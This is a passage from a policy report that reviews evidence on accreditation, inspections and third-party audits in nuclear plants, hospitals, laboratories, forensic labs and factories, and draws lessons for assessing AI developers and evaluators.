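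For example, an analysis of a control-room operator's job might identify the task of recognising a leak when some instruments give misleading readings. The training objective would be to diagnose that leak correctly, and the operator would have to do so in a simulator. If operators who passed the course later misdiagnosed such a leak at work, the plant would have to change the course. This last requirement guards against decoupling because the plant can't meet it just by showing that staff attended.

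ISO/IEC 42001 would let an AI developer test its staff with a quiz. An assessor using the nuclear approach could ask which task each quiz question was based on, and whether the people who passed could do that task.

To renew its accreditation, a plant first evaluates its own training. A team from INPO and other plants then visits, watches lessons and simulator sessions, and interviews trainees and their supervisors. The plant's senior managers answer questions from the National Nuclear Accrediting Board, whose members include people from outside the nuclear industry. The board can renew the accreditation or put a programme on probation, which gives the plant a limited time to correct the problems before it returns to the board. A plant that fails to correct them can lose its accreditation.

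Accreditation also has some legal force. Since 1993 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required plants to use the systems approach to train staff for their main technical jobs. It generally accepts INPO accreditation as evidence that they do, but it can still inspect the training. A plant that lost accreditation could expect scrutiny from the commission.

Joseph Rees, a political scientist, describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO put pressure on chief executives. INPO rated each plant's overall operation, including training. At an annual meeting, its president showed the chief executives how each company had scored, by name. An executive whose plant did badly had to sit among peers who understood the score and whose own businesses would suffer if his plant had an accident. The industry's shared insurer also considered INPO's ratings when setting premiums.

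American reactors became more reliable between about 1980 and the late 1990s, as unplanned automatic shutdowns at a typical reactor fell from several a year to fewer than one. Better-trained operators probably contributed, because some shutdowns follow operators' mistakes. But after Three Mile Island the regulator also demanded better emergency procedures, control rooms and simulators, and INPO inspected much more than training. Every plant took part in accreditation, so there are no similar unaccredited plants to compare them with. It is reasonable to believe that accreditation helped, but we can't tell how much from the fall in shutdowns.

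The system has also had serious failures. In March 1987 the regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting the changes it wanted. After the shutdown, it sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and the chairman and the president left in 1988. INPO therefore put real pressure on executives, but it took the regulator's shutdown to force a change.

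In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining in that spot. Staff had noticed rust and clogged filters for years, and the owner had tried to postpone an inspection. Accredited training was standard across the industry by then. Better courses would have been of limited help, because managers had put production ahead of finding the source of the rust.

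An AI evaluator could use much of the nuclear plants' training method. It could list what the engineer on duty must do, such as notice unexpected network traffic, isolate a machine and preserve the logs, then test each task in a drill. It would have to repeat the job analysis far more often than a nuclear plant does, because the models and tools change within months.

The pressure between executives would be harder to copy because AI developers compete for the same customers. Most nuclear companies in the 1980s were regional monopolies that had little to lose by sharing embarrassing details with one another. But AI developers do share the nuclear companies' fear that one firm's accident could turn the public and legislators against all of them, which is probably the best reason to think such pressure might work.

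### Training and injuries under ISO 9001

ISO 9001 is a standard for managing the quality of products and services. Its rule on staff competence resembles the one in ISO/IEC 42001. ISO 9001 doesn't directly address workplace safety, and critics have worried that its many written procedures would make jobs more repetitive and cause more strain injuries.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that had not, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Adopters were much more likely to stay in business. Among the companies that survived, adopters also had faster growth in sales, jobs and average pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of their injuries did not.

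These results should ease the critics' fear, but they provide little evidence about training because the study measured pay, not hours of instruction or tests of skill. Higher pay could mean that workers had learned more or that business was good. Injuries changed little, whereas Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel later estimated a fall of about 20% for OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard. The two studies used different companies and methods, but the contrast fits the common-sense view that a certificate mostly affects what its standard covers. If so, a developer's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for information security is weak evidence that its staff know how to contain a model.

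### Hospital records before and after an inspection

Devkaran and O'Farrell followed the Abu Dhabi hospital for four years, one before its accreditation survey and three after. Each month, auditors drew a random sample of patient records and checked, for instance, whether staff had completed consent forms and assessed patients' pain. The researchers used an interrupted time series analysis, fitting one straight line to the monthly results before the survey and another to those after, to look for a sudden jump or a change of slope.

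Devkaran and O'Farrell (2014), in *The impact of hospital accreditation on clinical documentation compliance*, combined 23 measures into a single compliance score. It rose by 2.19 percentage points a month before the survey and dropped by 3.95 points just after it. The slope then fell by 2.16, which left a rise of 0.03 points a month, so compliance was practically flat. The researchers describe an "accreditation life cycle" with four phases:

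- In the initiation phase, the hospital gradually adopts the standards.
- In the last three to six months before the survey, staff know that it is close and compliance rises quickly.
- A slump follows once the surveyors have left.
- Compliance then wanders around a plateau well above its original level.

In their 2015 analysis of 27 measures, compliance three years after the survey was about 90%, some 20 points higher than at the start.

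That analysis also reports that accreditation had a significant negative effect on the slope of 13 measures and a positive effect on only one. For most of the 13, this means that a rapid rise ended. For example, one measure tracks compliance with the "time-out", a pause before an operation in which the team confirms that it has the right patient and procedure. Compliance started at about 26% and rose by 7.5 points a month, so the fitted line would have reached 116% after a year. The analysis then records a drop of 15 points, which brings the line back to about 101%. Much of the apparent drop may therefore come from fitting a straight line to a percentage that cannot exceed 100.

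Devkaran, O'Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of repeated hospital accreditation surveys on quality and reliability*, later studied a public hospital in the same city over eight years and three surveys. Average compliance was 89.2% before the first survey, 95.2% after it, 96.3% after the second and 97.4% after the third. The records show no new rush before the second and third surveys followed by a fall after each, the pattern expected if staff had let standards slip between visits. Scores also varied less from month to month, although that tends to happen anyway when a percentage approaches 100.

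Results from both hospitals partly support Power's argument that people who keep records every day get into the habit. Staff rushed to comply before the first inspection, and most of the new behaviour then became routine. But neither study had a comparison hospital, so other changes in Abu Dhabi's health system could explain part of the improvement. The measures also depend on what staff wrote down, and a completed pain form does not prove that anyone relieved the pain. The death rate at the private hospital did not detectably change.

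### Deaths during inspection weeks

American hospitals receive unannounced inspections because announced ones give staff time to prepare. In *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) used these inspections to test whether the presence of inspectors affects patients. They studied 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, using records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers older Americans. They compared patients admitted during an inspection week with those admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after.

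Of the patients admitted during survey weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the gap to 0.12 percentage points. That is about 290 fewer deaths among the nearly 245,000 patients admitted in survey weeks, with a margin of error from about 25 to 540. At major teaching hospitals, the adjusted gap was 0.38 percentage points.

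This is a strong design for its purpose. Patients did not know that inspectors were coming, and those admitted in survey weeks closely resembled those admitted in other weeks. Each hospital was compared with itself, so the result can't be explained by better hospitals seeking accreditation. The researchers also randomly shuffled the survey dates 1,000 times, and the real fall in deaths was larger than 99.5% of the changes from the shuffled dates.

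Nobody knows what staff did differently during inspections. Length of stay, infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile* and deaths from in-hospital cardiac arrest did not change significantly. Barnett compared the effect to drivers slowing down when they see a police car, according to Harvard Chan School's *Patients’ chance of dying decreases during hospital inspections*. Jena thought the distraction of an inspection might have harmed patients. He called it "an enormous fire drill" in Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (2017).

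If Barnett is right, staff were capable of better care than they gave in an ordinary week, and holding a certificate was not enough to make them give it. The finding also suggests that inspection changes care itself, because tidier paperwork alone would not save lives.

The study cannot show whether accreditation reduces deaths over the whole year. If a hospital improved permanently because of its last survey, its mortality would be lower in every week, so the comparison would not detect the improvement. The unchanged death rate at the Abu Dhabi hospital also does not contradict the American result, because the hospital was too small to reveal a difference of that size. It had about 15,000 inpatients a year, and researchers would need about 700,000 admissions in each period to reliably detect a gap of 0.12 percentage points at these death rates.

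### Do surprise visits find more problems?

Danish researchers tested this in a randomised trial of 23 public hospitals (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017, *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*). They gave each hospital a date for a meeting about its results and led it to expect surveyors two days before the meeting. The surveyors came when expected at 11 hospitals and about three months early at the other 12.

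The surveyors checked 113 indicators and found almost the same compliance in both groups, about 96%. In their discussion, the researchers report that non-compliance was 0.6 percentage points higher in the surprise visits, a gap well within the range of chance. They had expected a gap of about 5 points, which falls outside their margin of error.

But the hospitals had little reason to make themselves look better than usual, because they knew that the results would stay unpublished and would not affect their accreditation. The trial therefore shows that a warning made little difference when nothing was at stake, whereas a company renewing its certificate has something to lose. Ehlers and colleagues read an earlier Australian pilot as suggesting that more organisations would fail a short-notice survey than had failed their previous one, but Devkaran and colleagues read the same evidence as showing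 no increase in failures. Australia has nevertheless required its hospitals to accept short-notice assessments since July 2023.

An assessor could learn how an AI training site runs in ordinary weeks without visiting unannounced. Computers record who changed a network setting and when, so the assessor could pick random dates from the past year and ask for the logs, much as the Abu Dhabi auditors sampled patient records every month. The developer would have to store the logs where its staff could not alter them. The assessor would still need to watch people at work, because a log cannot show whether the engineer who silenced an alarm understood it.

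## Do accredited laboratories and research facilities do better work?

Accredited laboratories mostly score about the same as unaccredited ones when an organiser sends them samples with known answers. But some studies find that accredited laboratories produce fewer wildly wrong results or make fewer mistakes with newly introduced tests. Accredited animal research facilities in the United States had more recorded violations than unaccredited ones, though this may be because they are larger.

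Laboratories resemble AI evaluators more closely than hospitals do, because laboratories and evaluators both test what they are given and report a result that other people rely on. Laboratories are also easier to study than hospitals, because a researcher who prepares a sample knows what the laboratory should find.

### How proficiency tests work

In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the same material to many laboratories and compares each result with an "assigned value", its best estimate of the right answer. The organiser may know this value from preparing the sample, or may take it from expert laboratories or from the participants' typical result. Many schemes then score each laboratory with a formula:

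z = (result − assigned value) / standard deviation for the test

The organiser chooses the standard deviation to reflect how much competent laboratories' results should vary. Suppose the organiser prepares water with 8.0 micrograms of lead per litre and sets a standard deviation of 0.8. A laboratory that reports 9.8 is 1.8 too high, so z = 1.8 / 0.8 = 2.25. One that reports 5.4 is 2.6 too low, so z = −2.6 / 0.8 = −3.25.

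By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a score between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and a score beyond 3 in either direction is a failure that the laboratory has to investigate. So the first laboratory gets a warning and the second fails. If a laboratory's errors have exactly the expected spread and no bias, about one result in 20 will fall outside ±2 by chance, but only about one in 370 outside ±3.

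The choice of yardstick matters. If the organiser had set a standard deviation of 1.2, the first laboratory would have scored 1.5 and passed with the same result. (When the answer isn't a number, such as whether a tumour carries a mutation, organisers count right and wrong answers instead.)

### Do accredited laboratories score better?

In *Considerations on the efficacy of accreditation and laboratory performance*, Steel and Turner of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reviewed seven studies. Six found little or no benefit from accreditation and one found a large benefit. The six included a study of four proficiency schemes, among them one in clinical chemistry, and comparisons of laboratories that measured zinc in blood serum and cadmium in water.

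These studies could include only laboratories that took part in proficiency tests. Unaccredited laboratories that volunteer for such tests may be unusually conscientious, and the tests may have improved their work. Westgard, a training company for healthcare laboratories, says that laboratories that fail are more likely to stop offering the service, so bad laboratories may also disappear from the data. Accreditation might therefore make more difference among laboratories that don't take these tests.

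Groups with similar overall results can also differ in their worst results. In *The relationship between accreditation status and performance in a proficiency test*, Thompson, Mathieson and colleagues (2009) randomly chose 50 combinations of substance and food from a large proficiency scheme and compared results from methods that laboratories described as accredited with results from other methods. Excluding outliers, the two groups performed equally well, but outliers were about twice as common among the unaccredited methods.

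A client may care more about occasional large errors than about small differences in accuracy. A lead result that is 3% too high rarely matters, but a misplaced decimal point could close a waterworks or leave people drinking contaminated water. Accreditation could prevent such mistakes because it requires laboratories to check calculations and equipment. But a lower rate of large errors at accredited laboratories could also be a selection effect.

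The most detailed clinical comparison concerns tests that help doctors choose drugs for bowel and lung cancer. Tack, Schuuring and colleagues (2018), in *Accreditation, setting and experience as indicators to assure quality*, used several years of results from a European scheme that sends laboratories tumour samples with known mutations. They checked each laboratory's status with the accreditation bodies instead of relying on self-reports.

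In tests for NRAS, a bowel-cancer gene, accredited laboratories made about half as many errors as unaccredited ones in 2013 and 2014, when the test was new. Over the whole period from 2013 to 2016, they made an estimated 38% fewer errors, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Tack and colleagues say the advantage disappeared as unaccredited laboratories gained experience. The result for the whole period is weaker evidence of a benefit, but it doesn't show that the benefit had gone. For EGFR, a lung-cancer gene with many possible mutations, accredited laboratories made 45% fewer errors over the same period.

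Accredited laboratories in the bowel-cancer scheme also failed more often to give any usable answer. That may be a good sign, because a doctor who receives no answer can order another test, while one who receives a wrong answer may prescribe a useless drug. (The pattern was reversed for one of the lung-cancer tests.)

Experience seemed to matter at least as much as accreditation. Laboratories that tested between 10 and 99 samples a year for NRAS made 3.6 times as many errors as those that tested more. A small study of gene tests in Shanghai, *External Quality Assessment of Molecular Testing*, found no significant difference between accredited and unaccredited laboratories, but in the first round only one of four newcomers to the scheme got the top score, compared with all 13 laboratories that had taken part before. An AI evaluator that runs a biological-weapons test once a year might gain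 more from running it more often than from accreditation, although nobody has tested this.

### What do the audits find?

The results may be modest partly because audits mostly find faults that don't affect the work. Wilson, Smye and Wallace (2015), in *Meta‐audit of laboratory ISO accreditation inspections*, reviewed 333 audits at a public health laboratory in Northern Ireland between 2000 and 2013. Two scientists from outside the laboratory judged whether each fault was likely to make a result wrong or the service worse.

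In 143 audits, the auditors found nothing wrong. In another 170, they found only breaches of the standard with no clear effect on results or service, such as an out-of-date document. Seventeen audits found something that might have had an effect, and only one found a fault that probably did. (The remaining two looked into problems that the laboratory already knew about.)

Even that one fault came to light through proficiency samples, not the audits. A machine for counting bacterial colonies was giving wrong counts in certain circumstances. Auditors had looked at the machine without noticing, but staff investigated after five proficiency samples over ten months gave results outside the acceptable range.

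Wilson and colleagues conclude that accreditation is like a poor medical screening test, which raises many false alarms and finds little disease. They estimate that it added about a third to the laboratory's costs. Their article is openly hostile to accreditation and covers a single laboratory that was already performing well. Most of the faults that could have affected results dated from the first two years, when staff were new to accreditation. The audits may have helped fix the serious problems early and then had little left to find. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they expected to be audited, a benefit that counting faults would not measure.

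### Blind tests in Houston

Proficiency tests also have a weakness, because analysts nearly always know they are taking one. The sample arrives in unusual packaging, and an analyst may give it an extra hour or ask a colleague for help. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on disguised test samples than on declared ones.

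The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, began adding disguised tests to its ordinary work in September 2015. Its quality staff, who are separate from the analysts, invent a suspect and an offence, prepare the evidence and deliver it to the police property room. A real police officer's name appears on the request. By 2018 the center aimed to make these tests about 5% of each section's workload.

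It is hard to disguise a test from people who handle evidence every day. Analysts spotted some early tests because the handwriting was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff started writing with their non-dominant hand. A firearms examiner correctly identified one case as a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it. Anyone who spots a test wins a Starbucks gift card, and a wrong guess costs a dollar.

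By the end of 2018 the analysts had completed 901 tests, all satisfactorily, and had recognised 51 of them as tests. The tests also exposed faults in procedure that a declared test would probably have missed. For example, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for a fingerprint examination, and their drug analysis then made that examination impossible. The center added another check but still counted the case as satisfactory, so the perfect score included at least one case with a mistake.

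The firearms results show how much depends on the marking. Examiners compare the marks on bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun fired them. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, reported these comparisons from 51 blind cases:

| Truth | Examiners said same gun | Examiners said different guns | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 267 | 0 | 119 |
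| Different guns | 0 | 37 | 106 |

Every conclusion the examiners reached was correct, but when different guns had fired the items, they failed to reach one 74% of the time. The center counts an inconclusive answer as satisfactory if the evidence justifies it. This is fair for a crushed bullet, and managers deliberately made many of the cases difficult, but it also means examiners could avoid errors by often declining to decide.

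The sample is too small to prove that false matches are very rare. Even if the 143 comparisons of different guns were independent, a false-match rate of about 2% could still have produced none. They were not fully independent, since many came from the same cases. The center's own managers also prepared the evidence and judged the answers.

These results show that blind testing is practical, but they don't show what accreditation achieves, because the center was already accredited and published no comparison with an unaccredited laboratory. Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) said that the programme went beyond what accreditation required. Apart from staff time, the programme was often cheap. In 2018 the firearms tests cost nothing in supplies, though the blood samples for toxicology cost about $29,000. Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff.

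### The forensic laboratory in Washington, DC

ANAB accredited the forensic laboratories in Washington and Houston to the same standard. Washington's lost its accreditation in 2021 after outsiders re-examined some of its firearms work.

The dispute began when experts hired by prosecutors disagreed with the laboratory's finding that one gun had fired cartridge cases found at two murder scenes. The prosecutors brought in a team of outside firearms specialists to audit the unit. According to the team's *Audit Team Review of SNA Report* (2022), it wrote interim reports in June and August 2020 and a final one in March 2021.

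The laboratory's own checks had not resolved the problem. An internal team reviewed a complaint about a wrongly confirmed match in a national ballistics database and recommended no further action, according to the D.C. Department of Forensic Sciences' *Addendum Report of Complaint Inquiry Review*.

The accreditor had not raised concerns either. On 1 October, after the audit team had written both interim reports, ANAB (2020) issued a certificate that still covered firearms. Moore (2021) reported in *Embattled DC crime lab has accreditation suspended* that an ANAB official told the laboratory's scientific advisers in January 2021 that she had no reservations about the quality of its work.

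Less than three months later, ANAB (2021) suspended the whole laboratory. In its letter, ANAB cited "credible evidence" in the audit team's final report that the laboratory had "deliberately concealed information" from ANAB's assessors and engaged in fraudulent behaviour. The concealment partly excuses ANAB, since assessors cannot judge files they never see, but an accreditor that relies on a laboratory to show it the right files will have trouble catching dishonest managers. The prosecutors' experts depended less on the managers' cooperation because they could examine the cartridge cases themselves.

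The laboratory disputed the audit, arguing that only an accrediting body could carry out a proper one, according to Criminal Legal News' *DC Department Forensic Sciences Firearms Examination Unit Under Fire* (2021). Its director, Jenifer Smith, had earlier told Moore's news organisation that it was "a darn good lab" whose examiners were more cautious than prosecutors liked. The prosecutors were also a powerful customer with an interest in the results. In *D.C.’s Forensics Lab Fails to Achieve Independence* (2022), the city's auditor criticised them for acting outside the oversight system set up by law. She acknowledged, however, that her review did not examine the alleged misconduct in much depth, according to WTOP's *New report faults DC crime lab’s internal oversight* (2022).

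A later review supported much of the concern about the laboratory's work. SNA International, a consultancy hired by the mayor, assessed the laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025 and found many failings. It recommended re-examining cases from the fingerprint unit as well as the firearms unit, according to DCist's *Report details systematic failures at DC crime lab*. SNA had the advantage of hindsight, but it used the same standard as ANAB, so the standard was probably less to blame than the way ANAB had applied it.

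Withdrawal changed what leaders did. ANAB withdrew the accreditation in May 2021, Smith resigned soon afterwards, and the laboratory stopped its casework and sent evidence elsewhere. The withdrawal also did harm. The suspension covered DNA and drug analysis as well as firearms, and in 2023 the chief federal prosecutor in Washington said the fallout had kept his office from charging suspects in some cases, according to WTOP's *DC crime lab appears to regain partial accreditation* (2023). The biology and chemistry units regained accreditation around the end of that year, and the whole laboratory did later. Regaining accreditation shows that the laboratory had satisfied ANAB again, as it had in October 2020.

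An accreditor of AI evaluators could use the prosecutors' method and have a second team re-examine the raw records of a few finished evaluations, chosen by the accreditor. It would also need to be able to suspend one kind of test without closing the whole evaluator, because few teams can do these evaluations and developers might struggle to replace one that lost its accreditation.

### Violations at animal research facilities

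Accreditation of animal research facilities is closer to the certification of AI training sites, because the accreditor approves the place where the work happens. The main accreditor, AAALAC International, is a private body that visits on scheduled dates every three years and keeps its findings confidential. Many American funders rely on its approval, and the Defense Department waives its own inspection of accredited suppliers and research contractors.

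Government vets also inspect these facilities under the Animal Welfare Act and publish the violations they find. *Does Accreditation by the Association for Assessment and Accreditation of Laboratory Animal Care International ...* (Goodman, Chandna and Borch, 2014) uses those records to compare 315 accredited facilities with 508 unaccredited ones over fiscal years 2010 and 2011. The accredited facilities averaged 2.13 violations each, and the unaccredited ones averaged 1.56.

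Accredited facilities were also much larger, averaging 4,194 regulated animals, which exclude laboratory-bred rats and mice, compared with 1,111 at unaccredited ones. Goodman and colleagues adjusted for the number of animals and for region, because eastern facilities tended to have more violations. Accredited facilities still had 24% more violations, with a margin of error from about 1% to 52%.

The adjustment for size may have been too weak. In the statistical model, a facility with 4,000 animals would have only about 8% more violations than an otherwise identical one with 100, which seems too small a difference. Per thousand animals, accredited facilities had about 0.5 violations and the others 1.4. But that comparison probably makes large facilities look better than they are, since inspectors check only a sample of the work and a single violation can affect hundreds of animals. With a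 proper adjustment for size, accredited facilities could turn out to have either more or fewer violations than the others.

The types of violation also suggest that a facility's size affects how many it has. The two groups had similar numbers of violations for oversight committees and record-keeping, but accredited facilities did worse on veterinary care, staff qualifications and the animals' living conditions. A facility with four times as many animals has more cages and staff in which to find a fault, but it doesn't need four times as many committees. The results therefore don't have to mean decoupling, in which committees are well run but care is poor.

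Inspection frequency could widen the gap. The law requires at least one visit a year, but inspectors visit facilities with repeated violations at least every six months. More visits give inspectors more chances to record violations, and the study did not adjust for the number of visits. It also counted every violation equally, from paperwork errors to inadequate anaesthesia for 50 goats.

Goodman and Chandna worked for People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), which campaigns against animal experiments, and Borch was its paid consultant. The government collected the data, so PETA's involvement casts more doubt on the choice of analysis than on the counts. AAALAC's executive director, Christian Newcomer, replied in *Science* with *A defense of animal welfare accreditation* (2015). He and John McGlone also replied in the journal that had published the study, with *Comment on AAALAC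 International and Compliance With Animal Welfare Laws* (2015). Goodman (2015) answered that AAALAC had failed to "meaningfully address" the concerns about its programme.

Goodman and colleagues claim in their abstract that accreditation does not improve compliance, but a comparison at a single point in time cannot show that. They excluded 59 facilities whose accreditation status changed during the two years, although these could have provided a before-and-after comparison.

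The study is more useful for deciding how often to inspect facilities. A research federation proposed that the government take accreditation into account when reducing inspections, and PETA (2018) cited the study in opposing the idea. For this decision, the government only needs to know whether accredited facilities have fewer problems, and on these figures they did not.

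## Does it matter who chooses, pays and checks the assessor?

When researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors of polluting factories, false reports of compliance fell by about 80% and the dirtiest factories cut their pollution. Other evidence suggests that changing only the payer has a smaller effect. AI evaluators who take no money from developers still depend on them, because they need permission to test an unreleased model.

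### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that are likely to pollute heavily have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the original scheme, the factory chose the auditor and paid the fee. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

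Regulators, auditors and factories all told researchers that the scheme's audit reports were unreliable, even though its rules looked strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified them every two years. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

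Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report an experiment that they ran with the regulator at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for new rules, which applied in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
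- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

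Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of those plants met the legal limit for particles in chimney gas, but the colleges repeated the measurements and found that 59% exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one just below the limit, because a much lower one might look suspicious.

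The pattern held across other pollutants. Of every 100 readings under the old rules, about 56 were truly within the limit, and auditors wrongly reported another 29 as within it. The new rules reduced that number to about 5.

About six months after the last audit, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own network, gives the reduction as 28%. This estimate is less certain than the one for false reports because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. It fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, though they give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was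 too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. The regulator's response to violations probably explains this. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's power made up less than 10% of its responses to plants slightly over a limit, but over 70% of its responses to plants at more than ten times the limit. Accurate audits therefore changed conduct mainly where a bad report was likely to have serious consequences. An accurate report on an AI model might change little if nobody who reads it can delay the model's release.

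### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four parts, because every plant under the new rules got all four. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part alone, but they found some weaker evidence about individual parts.

| Part of the reform | How it could fail alone | Evidence on its separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Auditors might still skip measurements if the fee did not cover them | None |
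| Flat fee from a pool | Auditors could keep the extra money, or plants could bribe them | None for the pool; higher income alone does not explain the results |
| Repeat measurements | Plants could still shop for a lenient auditor | Tentative sign of a benefit |
| Bonus for accuracy | Bonuses need repeat measurements to show who was accurate | Reported pollution jumped when bonuses began |

The evidence on bonuses comes from their timing. Under the new rules, reported pollution fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, just as the bonuses began. There was no similar jump under the old rules. Something else could have changed at the same time, but it would have had to affect only one group.

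The evidence on repeat measurements is more useful for AI. Some audit firms worked under both the old and the new rules. When the colleges had recently re-measured one of a firm's clients, the firm reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, where the client still chose and paid it. Duflo and colleagues suggest that these firms realised somebody might check their work there too. They call the finding tentative, but it implies that checking may help even when the client still pays.

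Firms that worked under both sets of rules also reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules. The old system had therefore led firms to do worse work than they could, and the reform didn't succeed just by attracting more honest firms. Accreditation tests whether an assessor is competent, so it may miss this problem entirely.

Gujarat later adopted much of the reform. According to 3ie (2019), a research funder that supported the study, the regulator approved the changes in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL says that software now assigns auditors at random and that factories pay a fixed amount. In the experiment, factories paid nothing for the audits because the pool held money raised for the study. Duflo and colleagues warn that the benefits could shrink over time, for instance if the people who repeat the measurements start colluding with the auditors. J-PAL gives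 no figures on the accuracy of reports since the statewide change.

### What makes factory auditors report more violations?

Multinational companies often hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits, which one large auditing firm conducted at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

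Audits recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer did. That is about 0.6 of a violation per audit, a far smaller effect than Gujarat's reform had. The buyer usually wants to know about problems, so having it pay should help. But even when a factory paid, the multinational buyer had required the audit and would see the result, so the factory had less freedom than a Gujarati plant to shop for a favourable report.

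The assessors themselves also made a difference:

- Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before recorded 4% fewer violations.
- Each extra training course that the best-trained member had taken went with 0.14 more violations, so seven courses added about one.
- All-female teams recorded 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams 7% more.
- More experience went with more violations, though the gain shrank as experience grew.

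Auditors recorded only slightly more violations on unannounced visits, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Having a graduate degree also made no clear difference, but specific training in auditing did. An accreditor that judges assessors mainly by their CVs may therefore be giving weight to the wrong qualification.

Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences between factories. The auditing firm assigned staff mainly by language and availability, so it probably was not sending its strictest people to the worst factories. But who paid for the audit was not random. The bigger limitation is that the study had no repeat measurements, so it can't show whether a team that reports more violations is more observant or merely fussier. In the Gujarat study, the researchers could tell which reports were wrong.

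### The Ali Enterprises fire

On 20 August 2012 the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, obtained a certificate for decent and safe working conditions under the SA8000 standard. A fire there on 11 September killed more than 250 people. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case* lists three organisations involved in the certification: SAI, which owned the standard; SAAS, which accredited certifiers; and RINA, the Italian company that issued the certificate.

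Short and colleagues describe locked emergency exits and barred windows, both clear breaches of the standard. A computer simulation by the research group Forensic Architecture found that a few more exits, accessible stairs and clear signs would have saved many lives, according to ECCHR's *The KiK/Pakistan case in Germany*. (ECCHR is a human rights group that supported legal action over the fire, and KiK was a German retailer that bought from the factory.)

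Staging explains part of the failure. A worker, Aleem Ahmed, told Clean Clothes Campaign that fire extinguishers were installed only on the days when auditors visited. Managers can also unlock a door just for the visit. But a missing staircase is hard to hide from anyone who walks around the building, so the audit must have failed in another way too. RINA, whose name was on the certificate, had passed the job to a subcontractor.

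In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted men of starting the fire deliberately, but that doesn't excuse the state of the building. Saeeda Khatoon, who lost her only son, made the same point in Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures*, saying that any back exits were blocked or locked.

Survivors and campaigners struggled to hold the certifier to account. In 2018 they filed a complaint against RINA with the Italian office that handles disputes under the OECD's rules for multinational companies (ECCHR's *OECD complaint against Italian auditor RINA* (2018) sets out their case). Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* reports that, after months of mediation, RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have paid the families and obliged it to improve its audits. Most of these details come from RINA's opponents, but nobody disputes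 that the certificate was three weeks old when the building burned.

This one disaster shows that an accredited certifier can miss faults that a second visitor would probably have seen, but not how often certificates fail or that a different payer would have prevented it. The US government sends second visitors to hospitals.

### Re-inspecting accredited hospitals

An American hospital has to meet federal safety conditions before Medicare will pay it. Most hospitals satisfy this rule by paying a private accreditor to inspect them. The government has traditionally checked the accreditors by asking state inspectors to visit a sample of accredited hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit. It can then compare the two sets of findings.

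In 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined these comparisons for 500 hospitals accredited by the largest accreditor, now called the Joint Commission. State inspectors had found serious deficiencies at 157 of them between 2000 and 2002. The accreditor had missed those deficiencies at 123 of the 157, or 78%.

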